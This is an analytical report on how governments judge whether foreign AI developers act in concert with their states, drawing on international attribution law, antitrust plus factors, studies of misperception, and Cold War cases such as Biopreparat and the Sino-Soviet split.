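# Whether foreign AI developers and their governments act as a bloc, and how states judge it

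## What it means for developers and governments to act as a bloc

Companies train most of the world's advanced AI models, and governments closely watch the companies of rival countries. A threat assessment is a government's judgement of what a rival can do, what it intends and who makes its decisions. In AI, it is often unclear whether a state should treat a powerful model as the act of the foreign company that trained it or of that company's government. Officials who attribute the model to the government will interpret its launch as a move by a state, but if they attribute it to the company, they may treat the launch as a trade matter and be surprised if the company was following government orders.

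Intelligence agencies judge whether foreign developers and their governments act as a bloc when they estimate how far a rival's military can draw on commercial laboratories. Legislatures make the same judgement when they vote on whether to bar a foreign model from government computers. Export-control offices make it when they add names to lists such as the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. AI companies make it when they choose which foreign customers to serve and which accounts to close. An analyst can revise a mistaken estimate the next month, but a company wrongly added to the Entity List loses suppliers straight away. Punishing a company may therefore require much stronger evidence than watching it.

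In this report, a bloc is a set of actors that share goals on a given issue and coordinate their actions by agreement or instruction. The same actors may form a bloc on one issue but not on another. For example, a developer (a company or institute that trains advanced models, also called a lab) may work closely with a ministry on chip supply while fighting it over censorship rules. People often simplify by making the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a country or alliance as if it had one mind, one plan and full control of its parts. Psychologists have studied why people make this assumption, which is sometimes correct.

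### Five relations that look alike from outside

Foreign observers mostly see outcomes, such as a model release or a purchase of chips. At least five different relations could lie behind them.

- Shared goals: the actors want the same thing. A developer's founder and a minister both want their country to stop depending on imported chips.
- Parallel conduct: several actors do the same thing because each has the same reason to, without agreement. Three developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because each has found that free downloads win users it could not win with a paid product.
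- Coordination: actors adjust what they do to one another through contact or agreement. Two developers arrange that one will build a coding model and the other a model for video.
- Direction: a government instructs a company to do a particular thing. A ministry tells a developer to train its next model on domestic chips.
- Latent control: a government has the power to compel a company later, whether or not it is using that power now. China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, is the example that American officials cite most.

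Any of these can hold without the others. Two developers can both want their country to succeed and never communicate, because they compete for customers. Developers can publish their models at the same time for different reasons, one to sell cloud computing and another because its founder believes in open science. Rivals with no larger aim in common can still coordinate on a technical standard. A ministry can order a company to use chips that its engineers dislike. It can also send instructions to a company that has moved its owners and servers abroad, and get no response. A government can also hold a legal power to compel a company for years without using it, even when the company's managers share none of its officials' aims.

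By the definition above, a bloc needs shared goals and either coordination or direction. Parallel conduct alone is not enough. For example, a US advisory of September 2026 accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, which they could have done with or without a common plan. Latent control is not enough either, but assessors have good reason to consider it because it affects what could happen in a crisis.

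A company that obeys its government unwillingly is hard to classify. It acts with the government only as long as someone checks. An assessor who treats the two as united will not expect the company's delays, half-measures and lobbying, and will overestimate what the government can get from it.

### Among developers, with their government, between governments

People claim unity at three levels: among a country's developers, between those developers and their government, and among allied governments. Evidence about one level is of little use in judging another. A government might direct five developers separately while the five poach one another's staff and undercut one another's prices. Developers might work together to resist a ministry. Two governments might sign a treaty on AI while companies in each country refuse to do business with the other for fear of sanctions.

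In practice, people conflate the levels. They turn a finding that one company took state money into a claim about "Chinese AI", and then into a claim about the authoritarian powers as a group, though each step needs its own evidence.

No settled test exists for an AI bloc, but lawyers have answered similar questions more precisely than most officials talk about AI. International law has rules for when a private group's act counts as a state's, which fit the relationship between a developer and its government. For relationships among developers, competition law has rules for when rival firms that act in parallel have agreed to do so.

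### When a private act counts as a state's act

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, set out the main rules in its articles on state responsibility. A state is generally not responsible for what private people and companies do, with narrow exceptions. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as an army or a ministry. Under Article 5, it is responsible for a body that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when the body acts in that capacity. Under Article 11, it is responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

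Article 8 matters most for companies. It makes private conduct an act of the state if the person or group is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Mačák, writing on cyber operations, reads instructions, direction and control as three separate standards, any one of which is enough. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, direction or control counts only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation and the conduct was an integral part of it.

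Two international courts have set different tests for how much control makes a state responsible for a group's acts. The International Court of Justice set its test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), which concerned abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained, equipped and helped to plan operations. The court required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place, and did not find it. The contras' heavy dependence on American money was not enough. The court did hold the United States responsible for the acts of a smaller set of Latin American operatives who had mined Nicaraguan ports, because American agents had paid them, supervised them and given them specific instructions. It also held the United States responsible for its own part in helping the contras. A state can therefore be responsible for helping a group without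 being responsible for everything the group does, a distinction people often overlook when discussing state-funded AI companies.

The appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, ICTY (1999), found this too strict. In the case of Duško Tadić, they had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had been acting for the government in Belgrade. They held that "overall control" is enough for an organised, hierarchical armed group. The state must do more than finance and equip the group. It must also coordinate or help plan the group's military activity, but it need not order each act. The judges reasoned that members of such a group follow its chain of command, so whoever controls the group controls them, and that a state could otherwise avoid responsibility by pointing to the lack of written orders.

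The dispute continues. The commission played it down in its commentary, reasoning that the tribunal dealt with the criminal guilt of individuals and the International Court with the responsibility of states. The tribunal had already rejected that reasoning. In its view, whether someone acted for a state is a preliminary question with the same answer for both purposes. The International Court then applied effective control again in its judgment on genocide in Bosnia and declined to attribute the killings at Srebrenica to the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, as Cassese (2007) recounts in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. Rowe (2025) argues that the court's test lets states off too easily and that it should adopt overall control in armed conflicts.

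The dispute has limited importance for AI companies, because under either court's approach state investment in a developer would not by itself turn the developer's models into acts of the state. The tribunal kept its looser test for groups with a military structure. For individuals and other groups, it required either specific instructions for the act in question or public approval of it afterwards. Its example of approval was the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The students who stormed the building did not act for Iran at first, but became its agents once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. A commercial developer is not militarily organised, so it falls under the stricter rule on the tribunal's wording, although one could argue that its chain of command makes it more like a militia than a crowd of students.

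Separate rules apply between allied governments. Under Articles 16 to 18, a state shares responsibility for another state's wrongful act if it knowingly aids the act, directs and controls it, or coerces the other state into it. A government that supplied a partner with AI for targeting, knowing that the partner would use it on civilians, might be responsible for aiding the act. Only some of these relations involve a common purpose, and allies are barely acting as a bloc if one has to coerce the other.

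These tests are of limited use to a threat assessor because they look backwards and concern wrongful acts. Training a model or giving it away is usually lawful, and an assessor wants to know what a government could demand next year as well as what it ordered last year. This branch of law gives little weight to such latent control. The standard of proof is also high. Chatham House (2026), in a study of Russia's use of hackers and contractors against Ukraine, separates technical attribution (whose machines and code), political attribution (a government publicly naming another) and legal attribution. Governments make political attributions fairly often but seldom go on to make legal ones, partly because control over a proxy is hard to prove. A minister who announces that a foreign state "was behind" something may have met only the political standard.

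### When moving together counts as agreeing

When companies raise their prices in the same week, they may have agreed to do so, or each may have watched the others and followed, which is lawful in the United States. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) traces how American courts have tried to tell the two apart in competition cases. The Supreme Court held in 1954 that consciously parallel behaviour does not by itself prove a conspiracy. In *Matsushita* (1986) it added that conduct as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy cannot by itself support an inference of conspiracy. In *Twombly* (2007) it extended this demand to the start of a lawsuit, so a plaintiff who alleges only parallel conduct and asserts that there was a conspiracy does not reach the stage of seeing the defendants' documents.

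Courts do not require a signed agreement, however. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court found it sufficient that film distributors knew of an invitation to act together and went along with it. A government that publishes a national AI plan issues something like that invitation to every developer at once. A developer goes beyond parallel conduct if it changes its business to fit the plan, knowing that its competitors received the same invitation, but not if it only praises the plan in its annual report, which commits it to nothing.

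Before inferring an agreement from parallel conduct, courts look for "plus factors", further facts that make independent action less likely. The main ones that Kovacic and colleagues list are acts against a firm's own interest unless others do the same, behaviour that makes sense only as part of a joint plan, regular opportunities to communicate, unusually high profits, and contrived or missing business reasons for suspicious conduct. Courts also count a concentrated market, since a few firms can strike and police a bargain more easily than many can. But concentration is ambiguous evidence, because a few firms can also watch one another closely enough to act alike without a bargain. The same ambiguity arises in advanced AI, an industry of few firms.

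Kovacic and colleagues criticize judges for listing plus factors without ranking them, and propose ranking them by probability. The strength of a sign as evidence depends on how much more likely it is under coordination than under independent action. In an invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a country's developers are coordinating, and then sees them all publish open-weight models. If they would do that 80% of the time when coordinating and 70% of the time when not, the estimate should rise to about 22%. If the assessor instead sees one developer turn down a profitable contract so that a competitor can have it, and this would happen 30% of the time with coordination and 3% without, the estimate should rise from 20% to about 71%. The open releases are much weaker evidence than the contract, though they will probably get more press coverage.

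One can apply all this too strictly. Leslie (2021), in *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation*, objects that federal courts increasingly throw out each piece of circumstantial evidence as insufficient on its own, although the Supreme Court has told them to weigh the evidence as a whole. Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, but only if they are separate, and signs that all trace back to the same subsidy are closer to a single sign.

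Courts are also cautious because American price-fixers can face triple damages and prison, and because judges worry about deterring honest firms from cutting prices. These concerns apply only partly to a threat assessor. Kovacic and colleagues suggest requiring less proof when the remedy is milder. Applied to AI, that would mean requiring little evidence to collect more information on a developer, and much more to cut off its access to chips.

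### Degrees of government involvement

Both bodies of law give a yes-or-no answer. Officials often need something in between, and in the study of cyberattacks they have had it for some time. In *Beyond Attribution*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, Healey (2012) argued that analysts focused too much on tracing the attacking machines. For policymakers, "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?" and is often easier to answer. Healey proposed a spectrum of state responsibility for assessing blame.

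At the mild end of the scale, a government forbids attacks from its territory and helps to stop them, or tries to but lacks the means. The next steps, in order, are to ignore a known attack, encourage it, shape it with some support, coordinate it by suggesting details, and order it outright. At the far end, the government's own forces carry out the attack, either rogue or under command, or do so together with outsiders. The steps from ignoring to ordering apply well to AI companies. A government might know that a developer is training its model on a foreign competitor's outputs and do nothing, or it might praise the result, lend the developer computers, suggest a target, or give the order. The competitor would suffer much the same harm in every case, but the remedy would differ, because a government that merely ignores a practice can end it by enforcing its own rules.

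Healey's approach would hold nations responsible for major attacks that start on their territory or that their citizens carry out. That may be a sensible way to make governments police their own hackers, but as a description of who decided what, it relies on the unitary-actor assumption. The vocabulary can also blur the steps it was meant to separate. The think tank interface, for instance, uses "state-backed" for everything on the spectrum from encouraged to fully integrated, so someone who reads that phrase in a report about an AI company cannot tell whether a ministry ordered the action or only encouraged it.

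### Signs to check in every case

Six observable signs follow from these standards. They apply at all three levels, with some adjustment, and none settles a case alone.

- Who pays. Grants, state shareholdings, cheap computing and government contracts all count, and they are often public. Money shows an interest in the result. It becomes evidence of direction when it comes with conditions about particular acts, or when the government withdraws it after a disagreement.
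- Who votes. Board seats, special shares and rights of veto matter more than the size of a stake, since a small shareholder with a veto can block what a large passive one cannot. Among allies, the equivalent is a vote in a joint body that can bind its members.
- Who gives orders. The best evidence is a dated instruction to a named company about a particular act. It is also the rarest in public. A national plan addressed to everybody is weaker, and a speech is weaker still.
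- Who has refused. A company that refuses its government and carries on unharmed is good evidence against control. If the government punishes it and it gives way, that points to control, and also to goals that the two did not share. A record with no refusals at all is hard to read, because agreement and fear both produce it.
- Who bears the cost. An actor that gives up money, customers or time for the sake of the others is doing what independent actors rarely do. It is worth checking whether somebody quietly compensated it, and whether it expected to profit later anyway.
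- Whether work is divided. Competitors duplicate one another's efforts, while partners leave each other room. Ordinary specialisation can look the same, so the telling case is a developer that drops a promising line of work because another has been given it.

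## Why assessors overstate or understate a rival's unity

Assessors work from incomplete evidence, so they will sometimes misjudge whether a rival's developers and ministries act together. They may also overstate unity more often than they understate it. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that actors tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. He gave the idea its own chapter in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and it remains the usual starting point for anyone who suspects that a government has seen coordination where there was none.

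### How separate acts come to look like a plan

The error begins when assessors want events to form a simple pattern. They already have a theory of what the rival wants, and new events are easier to absorb if they fit it. People are reluctant to admit, or even notice, that some events are unrelated to their theory, so they fit too many into it. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book of articles written for CIA analysts, gives a wartime example. Londoners worked out explanations for where German bombs fell and used them to decide where to live and when to take shelter, but a postwar study found that the pattern of hits was close to random.

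Assessors are more likely to overstate a rival's unity when they don't know about its internal disputes. Officials know their own government's disputes in detail, but they see only a rival's final policy. It is easy to construct a rational explanation for that policy, and Jervis points out that officials do this even though they know such an explanation would not fit their own policies. They therefore underestimate how much of the rival's conduct comes from bargaining, misunderstanding and subordinates who ignore instructions.

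Assessors who overstate a rival's unity mistake accidents for plans. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each grew more suspicious of the other even though both wanted a settlement. Victims of a harmful act are especially likely to conclude that it was meant to harm them.

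Governments also misjudge a rival's unity because they learn most about its policy from its foreign ministry, and tend to assume that everyone else there shares that ministry's position. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought that Japan was preparing to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly with Foreign Minister Motono, who belonged to the minority in favour of doing so. A delegation that discusses AI only with a technology ministry, or only with a founder who speaks good English, could make the same mistake.

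The same errors occur outside foreign affairs. Jervis cites a finding that Democrats and Republicans in the US House of Representatives each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united, which could not be true of both.

Heuer, drawing on Jervis's book, warned that analysts who assume central direction expect consistent behaviour from a government that may be bargaining or blundering, and read too much into a remark by an official who was speaking for nobody else. He warned that they also overestimate what outside pressure can achieve and mistake inconsistency for cunning. If one ministry praises a developer and another fines it in the same month, they see a trick, though the ministries may simply disagree.

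### Three ways to explain the same act

Graham Allison argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) that most analysts make the unitary-actor assumption without noticing. In what Allison called the Rational Policy Model (Model I), they treat the nation as a single actor that chooses its acts, and they explain an act by showing what goal it served. Allison offered two alternatives. The Organizational Process Model (Model II) treats an act as the output of large organisations following their routines. The Bureaucratic Politics Model (Model III) treats it as the outcome of bargaining among officials with different aims and unequal power.

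Allison compared interpreting a government's actions to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the moves. Most observers would assume that a single player was moving the pieces and trying to win. After several games, a careful observer might wonder whether a loose alliance of organisations was moving them, each following its own fixed procedure, or several players with different objectives were bargaining over every move.

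An analyst looks for different evidence under each model. If a developer publishes the weights of a powerful AI model, an analyst using Model I asks what the country gains from the release. Under Model II, the analyst asks about routine procedure, such as how the developer normally releases models, which offices have to sign off, and whether the date fits the usual schedule. Under Model III, the analyst asks who argued against the release, inside the company or in a ministry, and what they received for giving way.

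The choice of model has affected forecasts. In the mid-1950s, analysts reasoning in the style of Model I predicted that the Soviet Union would rapidly deploy large numbers of long-range bombers, and a few years later they predicted the same of intercontinental missiles. According to Allison, Model II would have lowered both estimates, because the air force was weak within the Soviet military and the ground forces at first controlled the strategic rockets. A build-up that large would also have required big shifts in the budget, and outsiders would have noticed the services fighting over them.

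Many analysts in the late 1960s expected Moscow to agree not to deploy missile defences. Allison thought this much less likely, because it would have meant virtually dismantling the Soviet organisation that ran them. He expected agreements to have more success if they left powerful players their resources. The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 limited missile defences but let Moscow keep the system it was building around the capital. This outcome was closer to Allison's forecast than to a ban, though it is only one case.

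Model III needs more information than outsiders usually have, which is a serious drawback when assessing a closed government. Allison treated the models as partial views to combine, and did not claim that unity is always an illusion. His most useful warning for an assessor may be his remark near the end of the article that an imaginative analyst can construct a rationale for any government act. Finding a rationale is therefore very weak evidence of a plan.

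### Experiments on perceived unity

Psychologists call the degree to which a group looks like a single thing its "entitativity". *The perception of the other in international relations* (Castano, Sacchi and Gries, 2003) reports two studies that varied how unified the European Union appeared to American citizens, some of whom saw it as an ally and others as an enemy. The more unified it appeared, the more closely participants' judgements of how harmful its actions were matched their existing image of it. Greater unity made the Union seem more threatening only to people who already saw it as an enemy. This suggests that apparent unity magnifies existing hostility rather than creating it.

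Rivals sometimes encourage the impression that they are united. *On the psychological function of flags and logos* reports experiments in which groups seemed more like real units, and more threatening, when they had a symbol. Members emphasised their symbols when they wanted the group to look united and intimidating. A government that launches a national AI plan with every major developer on stage may have a similar motive, so foreign assessors who take the ceremony at face value may overstate the rival's unity.

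People also find their own group's unity reassuring. Sacchi, Castano and Brauer (2009), in *Perceiving one's nation*, surveyed Americans and Italians and found that those who saw their nation as more unified felt safer and were more willing to attribute intentions to it. In a third study, a role-play about a fictitious situation, participants perceived less threat from an outside group when the researchers had made the participants' nation seem more unified.

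*Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry* (Myrick and Wang, 2024) tested whether learning about a rival's internal divisions makes people favour a more assertive policy towards it. In March 2022, it surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China online. Half of them, chosen at random, read an illustrated text about American political divisions, adapted from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The other half read nothing. Those who read the text were less likely to say that the two American parties often agree, which suggests they took it in. But the text had no detectable effect on how assertive they wanted China to be towards the United States (t = 0.13, p = 0.90), how strong they expected the United States to become (t = 1.2, p = 0.23) or how assertive they expected it to be towards China (t = 0.43, p = 0.67). Here t is the difference between the two groups' averages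 divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and values below about 2 are hard to tell from chance.

Myrick and Wang also compared how eight rival governments behaved before and after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Hostility towards the United States rose slightly, mostly in the form of mocking statements, and the rise lasted no more than two weeks. Their survey respondents apparently saw American quarrels as a domestic matter with little bearing on foreign policy. Foreigners can thus be well aware of a rival's divisions and still expect, often reasonably, that it will act abroad much as before.

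People can see a cooperative act as part of a scheme if they already have that scheme in mind. In *How China's Multilateral Engagement Shapes Threat Perception Amid Rising Authoritarianism*, Han, Han and Zhang (2025) found that Americans who read a report on China's contributions to international organisations saw China as less threatening. The effect disappeared when participants also watched a video about Chinese authoritarianism. The researchers attribute this to viewers seeing the same contributions as an attempt to undermine the international order.

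All these experiments sampled the public, and officials may judge differently. Heuer expected specialists to do better than policymakers without their expertise, because specialists know more about the pressures a foreign government is under. But Jervis describes an experiment in which advanced students of police administration saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Nobody could say which group was more accurate, but people whose job is to find threats may need less evidence before they see one.

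### Caution, collection and interests

Worst-case planning is one reason an assessor with none of these habits could still overstate unity. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign developer would pass customers' data to its military. If that would do ten units of harm and a precaution would do one, the precaution is worth taking, because the expected harm without it is two. The agency is right to act as if the developer obeys the military, even though the developer probably does not. Jervis accepted this reasoning and noted that officials who corrected for their suspicion would not always serve their own values. The error comes later, when someone drops the label "planning assumption" and the next report repeats the claim as an estimate.

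An agency's conclusions also depend on what it can collect. Governments publish their plans, speeches and laws, but rarely the minutes of a meeting at which a company told a ministry that its plan would not work. Evidence of accidents and botched orders tends to arrive years later, in memoirs and archives. *Remembering Richards J Heuer* (Studies in Intelligence, 2018) recounts that during the Cold War Heuer counted patterns in Soviet speeches to find political divisions, a slow way to learn what insiders in Moscow already knew. An assessor who reads mainly official documents will find a lot of agreement, because officials removed the disagreement before publishing them. But secrecy can also hide orders, which can make a rival look less united than it is.

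Assessors may have an interest in overstating or understating a rival's unity. An agency seeking money to counter a foreign programme has an easier case if the programme is large and centrally run. A domestic developer that wants subsidies or lighter regulation benefits if its foreign competitors look like arms of a state, while a chip company that sells to those competitors would rather they looked like ordinary customers. Legislators can draft and explain a ban on a whole country's products more easily than a list of companies with different records. They may also benefit from having a foreign enemy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes scholars who argue that an outside threat, such as the Soviet Union, helps to unite a divided nation. An assessor's interest in a claim is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind it, though it does not make the claim false.

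### Biopreparat and the opposite error

People who have learned to distrust tales of foreign conspiracy can overcorrect and understate a rival's unity. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years its leaders created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for microbiology and pharmaceuticals. Some of its institutes did make medicines and publish ordinary research, but the network also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, with defence ministry money and military officers in senior posts. It employed tens of thousands of people, many of whom did not know what their work was for.

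In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American officials rightly suspected a nearby military laboratory. Western governments did not have a good understanding of Biopreparat, the civilian half of the Soviet biological weapons programme, until after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the network. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

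Anyone who treated Soviet civilian and military biology as separate was therefore wrong, and most of the signs an outsider would check could not have corrected the mistake. The funding and the orders were secret. Interviews with staff would not have settled the question, because many employees could have sincerely denied that the programme existed. (Jervis notes that Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors to deceive their enemies more effectively.) Even good information about internal disputes might have misled an outsider. Alibek described persistent rivalry between Biopreparat's managers and the defence ministry's biological weapons directorate. An analyst who heard of it could have concluded that the civilians and the soldiers were not working together, when they were fighting over control of a shared programme.

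The Soviet case does not justify suspecting every civilian laboratory. The Soviet state owned all the institutes, and it hid their work because a treaty banned it. A commercial AI developer would find a secret of that size harder to keep, because it has investors, customers abroad and engineers who change jobs. It also has less reason to hide military work, since supplying AI to one's own military is usually legal. Assessors can therefore expect such work to produce contracts and tenders. If a long search finds none, that is stronger evidence that the work is not happening than it would have been in the Soviet case.

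### Telling an error from a sound inference

An assessor can wrongly believe that a rival is united without being biased. Jervis compares the problem to looking at a ball with one eye. A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can produce the same image on the retina, and nobody would call a wrong guess biased. The evidence about a rival is often that ambiguous, and the view that proves wrong may have had as much support at the time as the one that proves right. Jervis judges that Churchill was no more open-minded about Hitler than the appeasers were. CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that hindsight leads later critics to exaggerate how well they would have done and to understate how confusing the evidence was.

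A better sign of error is that the assessor treated evidence as proof when it fitted the alternative equally well. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway, but they expected the ships to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' early course was consistent with either a breakout or an invasion of Norway, yet both governments took it as confirmation of a breakout. Assessors can make the same mistake with simultaneous model releases, which are consistent with both coordination and competition among developers.

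One case cannot show that an assessor tends to overstate a rival's unity. That takes a record of many judgements, including those in which the rival really was united and those in which the assessor correctly said it was not. People are bad at seeking out such a range of cases. Heuer reports an experiment in which nurses went through 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a symptom was related to a disease. The two appeared together on 25 cards, no more often than chance would produce, but 18 of 19 participants in one run saw at least a weak relationship. More than half of them had based their judgement only on the cards that showed both.

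The same objection applies to Jervis's own hypothesis. Jervis supported it with well-chosen historical examples rather than a count of how often governments judged unity correctly, so the examples show that the error is plausible but not how common it is. It is also hard to establish whether a judgment was correct. In a later article, *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis conceded that the perceptions of later scholars are as good a measure of reality as anyone can have, and scholars may wait decades for the archives to open.

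Assessors cannot wait that long, but they can record their predictions in advance. An analyst who believes that a developer follows its ministry can name an order the developer would obey even at a loss, and an analyst who believes the developer is independent can name an order it would refuse. If the developer then refuses the first analyst's order, that analyst may say the refusal was staged. The Soviet case shows that this may be right, but the claim needs separate evidence, such as a payment or a witness. Without it, the analyst is treating both obedience and refusal as proof of unity, so nothing the developer does could count against the belief.

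## Two earlier judgements, on the communist bloc and on Japan's computer industry

Historians can now check two earlier judgements about foreign unity against a fairly full record. In the 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union and China acted as a single bloc, and some still believed it years after the two had fallen out. In the early 1980s many Americans and Europeans believed that Japan's government and its computer companies were carrying out a joint plan to lead the world in AI, but the companies had joined reluctantly and left the government to pay.

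### A real alliance with an early quarrel

Marc Selverstone's book *Constructing the Monolith* traces the belief in a single communist bloc to the late 1940s. According to the University of Virginia's summary (2009), American and British policymakers came to see communists everywhere as tools of the Kremlin, whatever their country or programme. Yugoslavia's communist government had already given them a reason to doubt this when it broke with Stalin in 1948 and survived.

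Opinion in Washington about China was still varied at that point. *American Perceptions of Sino-Soviet Relations* (Song, 2018), an honours thesis at Duke University, finds that opinion hardened in 1949 and 1950 because the Communists won the Chinese civil war, Senator Joseph McCarthy began a campaign against alleged communists in the US government, the National Security Council drafted a militant strategy paper known as NSC-68, and China entered the Korean War. Senior officials then held rigidly to the idea that the communist bloc was a monolith until about 1956, though opinions still varied somewhat at lower levels of the intelligence agencies.

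The officials who judged the Soviet Union and China to be a bloc had good evidence. The two countries signed a 30-year alliance in February 1950, and within a year Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea with Soviet weapons while Soviet pilots flew in the war. The two governments shared a goal in Korea and coordinated to reach it, so they acted as a bloc there.

China and the Soviet Union had also quarrelled from the start of their alliance. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part in the later debate, describes the treaty negotiations in *Calling the Sino-Soviet Split*, his history of how the agency judged the alliance. Mao complained afterwards that Stalin had refused to meet him or come to the telephone, and that Soviet officials had suggested he go sightseeing instead. American officials knew some of this at the time. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly accused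 the Soviet Union of trying to annex parts of China, and a few weeks later he noted privately that Mao was said to be "highly dissatisfied" with Soviet demands.

In September 1952 the US intelligence agencies completed *Relations Between the Chinese Communist Regime and the USSR*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. It was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement that the agencies send to the president. The agencies concluded that the Kremlin lacked the full control over China that it had over the countries of Eastern Europe. China's Communists had won power with little help from the Soviet army, and their leadership had been stable while Moscow repeatedly purged other parties. But China depended entirely on the Soviet Union for new heavy weapons.

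The agencies also listed what might eventually divide the two:

- old conflicts over Sinkiang, Mongolia and Manchuria
- China's wish to lead revolutionary movements in Asia
- Chinese impatience for results in Asia, when Moscow had interests all over the world to protect
- Soviet failure to supply machinery, or insulting conditions for supplying it
- a Soviet attempt to dominate China completely

They expected common ideology and common enemies to far outweigh all of these for the next two years, and they were right. Much of the list also held up over the following two decades. Their main mistake was to treat ideology only as a bond. By 1960 the two parties were fighting over who had the right to interpret it.

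### What readers of propaganda noticed

The first analysts to see trouble between China and the Soviet Union worked from newspapers and radio broadcasts. In April 1952 two CIA units that translated and studied foreign media reported that Soviet and Chinese propaganda differed over Soviet aid in Korea and over China's rank in the communist world. A longer study in 1953 looked at China's claim, coolly received in Moscow, that Mao had added something new to Marxist theory. The study suggested that if relations got worse, the first sign might be a disagreement about doctrine. According to Ford, the word "conflict" first appeared in one of these studies in November 1954.

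The work was difficult because the two governments rarely attacked each other by name, and instead criticised third parties or argued about historical precedents. In April 1960 the Chinese party journal *Red Flag* published a long article, "Long Live Leninism", which condemned only one living communist leader by name, Tito of Yugoslavia. Many observers concluded that relations with Moscow had not reached a new low. Bo Yibo, a senior Chinese official, wrote in his memoirs that the article's target had been the Soviet Union.

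According to Ford, history convinced these analysts more than anything else. They knew that tsarist Russia had taken more than 500,000 square miles that China claimed, that Moscow had pushed the Chinese Communists into disastrous urban uprisings in the 1920s and early 1930s, and that Stalin had given far more military help to their enemy Chiang Kai-shek than to Mao. To them, a cool review of Mao's theories looked like part of a long quarrel. Specialists in Soviet affairs and communist doctrine read the same broadcasts and tended to think their colleagues were making too much of them.

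In 1956 the CIA set up a Sino-Soviet Studies Group to work on the question full time. The group named its main series of papers after Esau, the biblical figure who lost his birthright to his younger brother. By 1959 it was writing about Soviet contempt for China's communes, the huge collective farms that Mao presented as a short cut to communism.

Ford was one of the officers whom colleagues treated as heretics, and he tells the story from their side. Their early papers were weaker evidence than they now look. Ford concedes that there was little hard evidence until about 1960 and that the heretics "happened to be correct" in their first analyses. The alliance was arguably getting stronger in the mid-1950s. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, agreed in 1954 to give up the Soviet naval base at Port Arthur, increased Soviet aid, and in 1957 promised to help China build an atomic bomb. Allen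 Whiting, a China scholar who later argued from inside the State Department that the split was real, reviewed the disagreements in a 1955 article, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA*, and concluded that they did not threaten the alliance. His conclusion was sound on the evidence of 1955. But if Khrushchev's memoirs are reliable, he had come home from Beijing in 1954 and warned his colleagues that conflict with China was inevitable.

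### How the agreed estimates changed

National Intelligence Estimates changed more slowly than the views of the CIA's own analysts, because every agency had to accept the wording. Some of the caution also came from inside the CIA. Ford, who wrote the first draft of the August 1960 estimate, recalls that board members of the CIA's Office of National Estimates insisted on weakening it. The sequence below comes from Ford's history and from the published estimates of 1952 and August 1961. The 1961 estimate, *Authority and Control in the Communist Movement*, is also in the Office of the Historian's collection.

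| Date | What the agencies agreed |
|---|---|
| September 1952 | China can act independently to some extent, but solidarity will hold for two years |
| January 1956 | No significant weakening of ties at least through 1960 |
| March 1957 | Conflicts of interest will probably arise but are highly unlikely to impair solidarity |
| July 1959 | Reconciling the two sides' interests will get harder, but neither has a feasible alternative to the alliance |
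| August 1960 | Discord has increased sharply, but the forces of cohesion will stay stronger for five years |
| December 1960 | A genuine resolution of the fundamental differences is unlikely |
| August 1961 | Neither a settlement nor an open rupture is likely for some time |
| February 1962 | The chance of avoiding a split in 1962 is no better than even |
| May 1963 | Incompatible national and party interests are the basic cause of the dispute |

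The biggest change came between August and December 1960. Communist parties had met in Bucharest in June, and CIA's *Sino-Soviet Relations* (1960), a briefing for the National Security Council, called the attempt there to achieve even nominal unity a complete failure. In July the Soviet Union had ordered its experts in China to leave within a month. The two sides clashed again in November at a conference of 81 parties in Moscow. Most important, American and allied intelligence services obtained copies of the angry letters the two parties had been circulating, including Khrushchev's denunciation of the Chinese as "madmen" who wanted war.

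Moscow's withdrawal of its experts was stronger evidence that the quarrel was real than any number of hostile articles. Two governments faking a quarrel could easily exchange insults, but they would be much less likely to remove the engineers who were building Chinese factories, or to give up the influence Moscow had gained by sending them.

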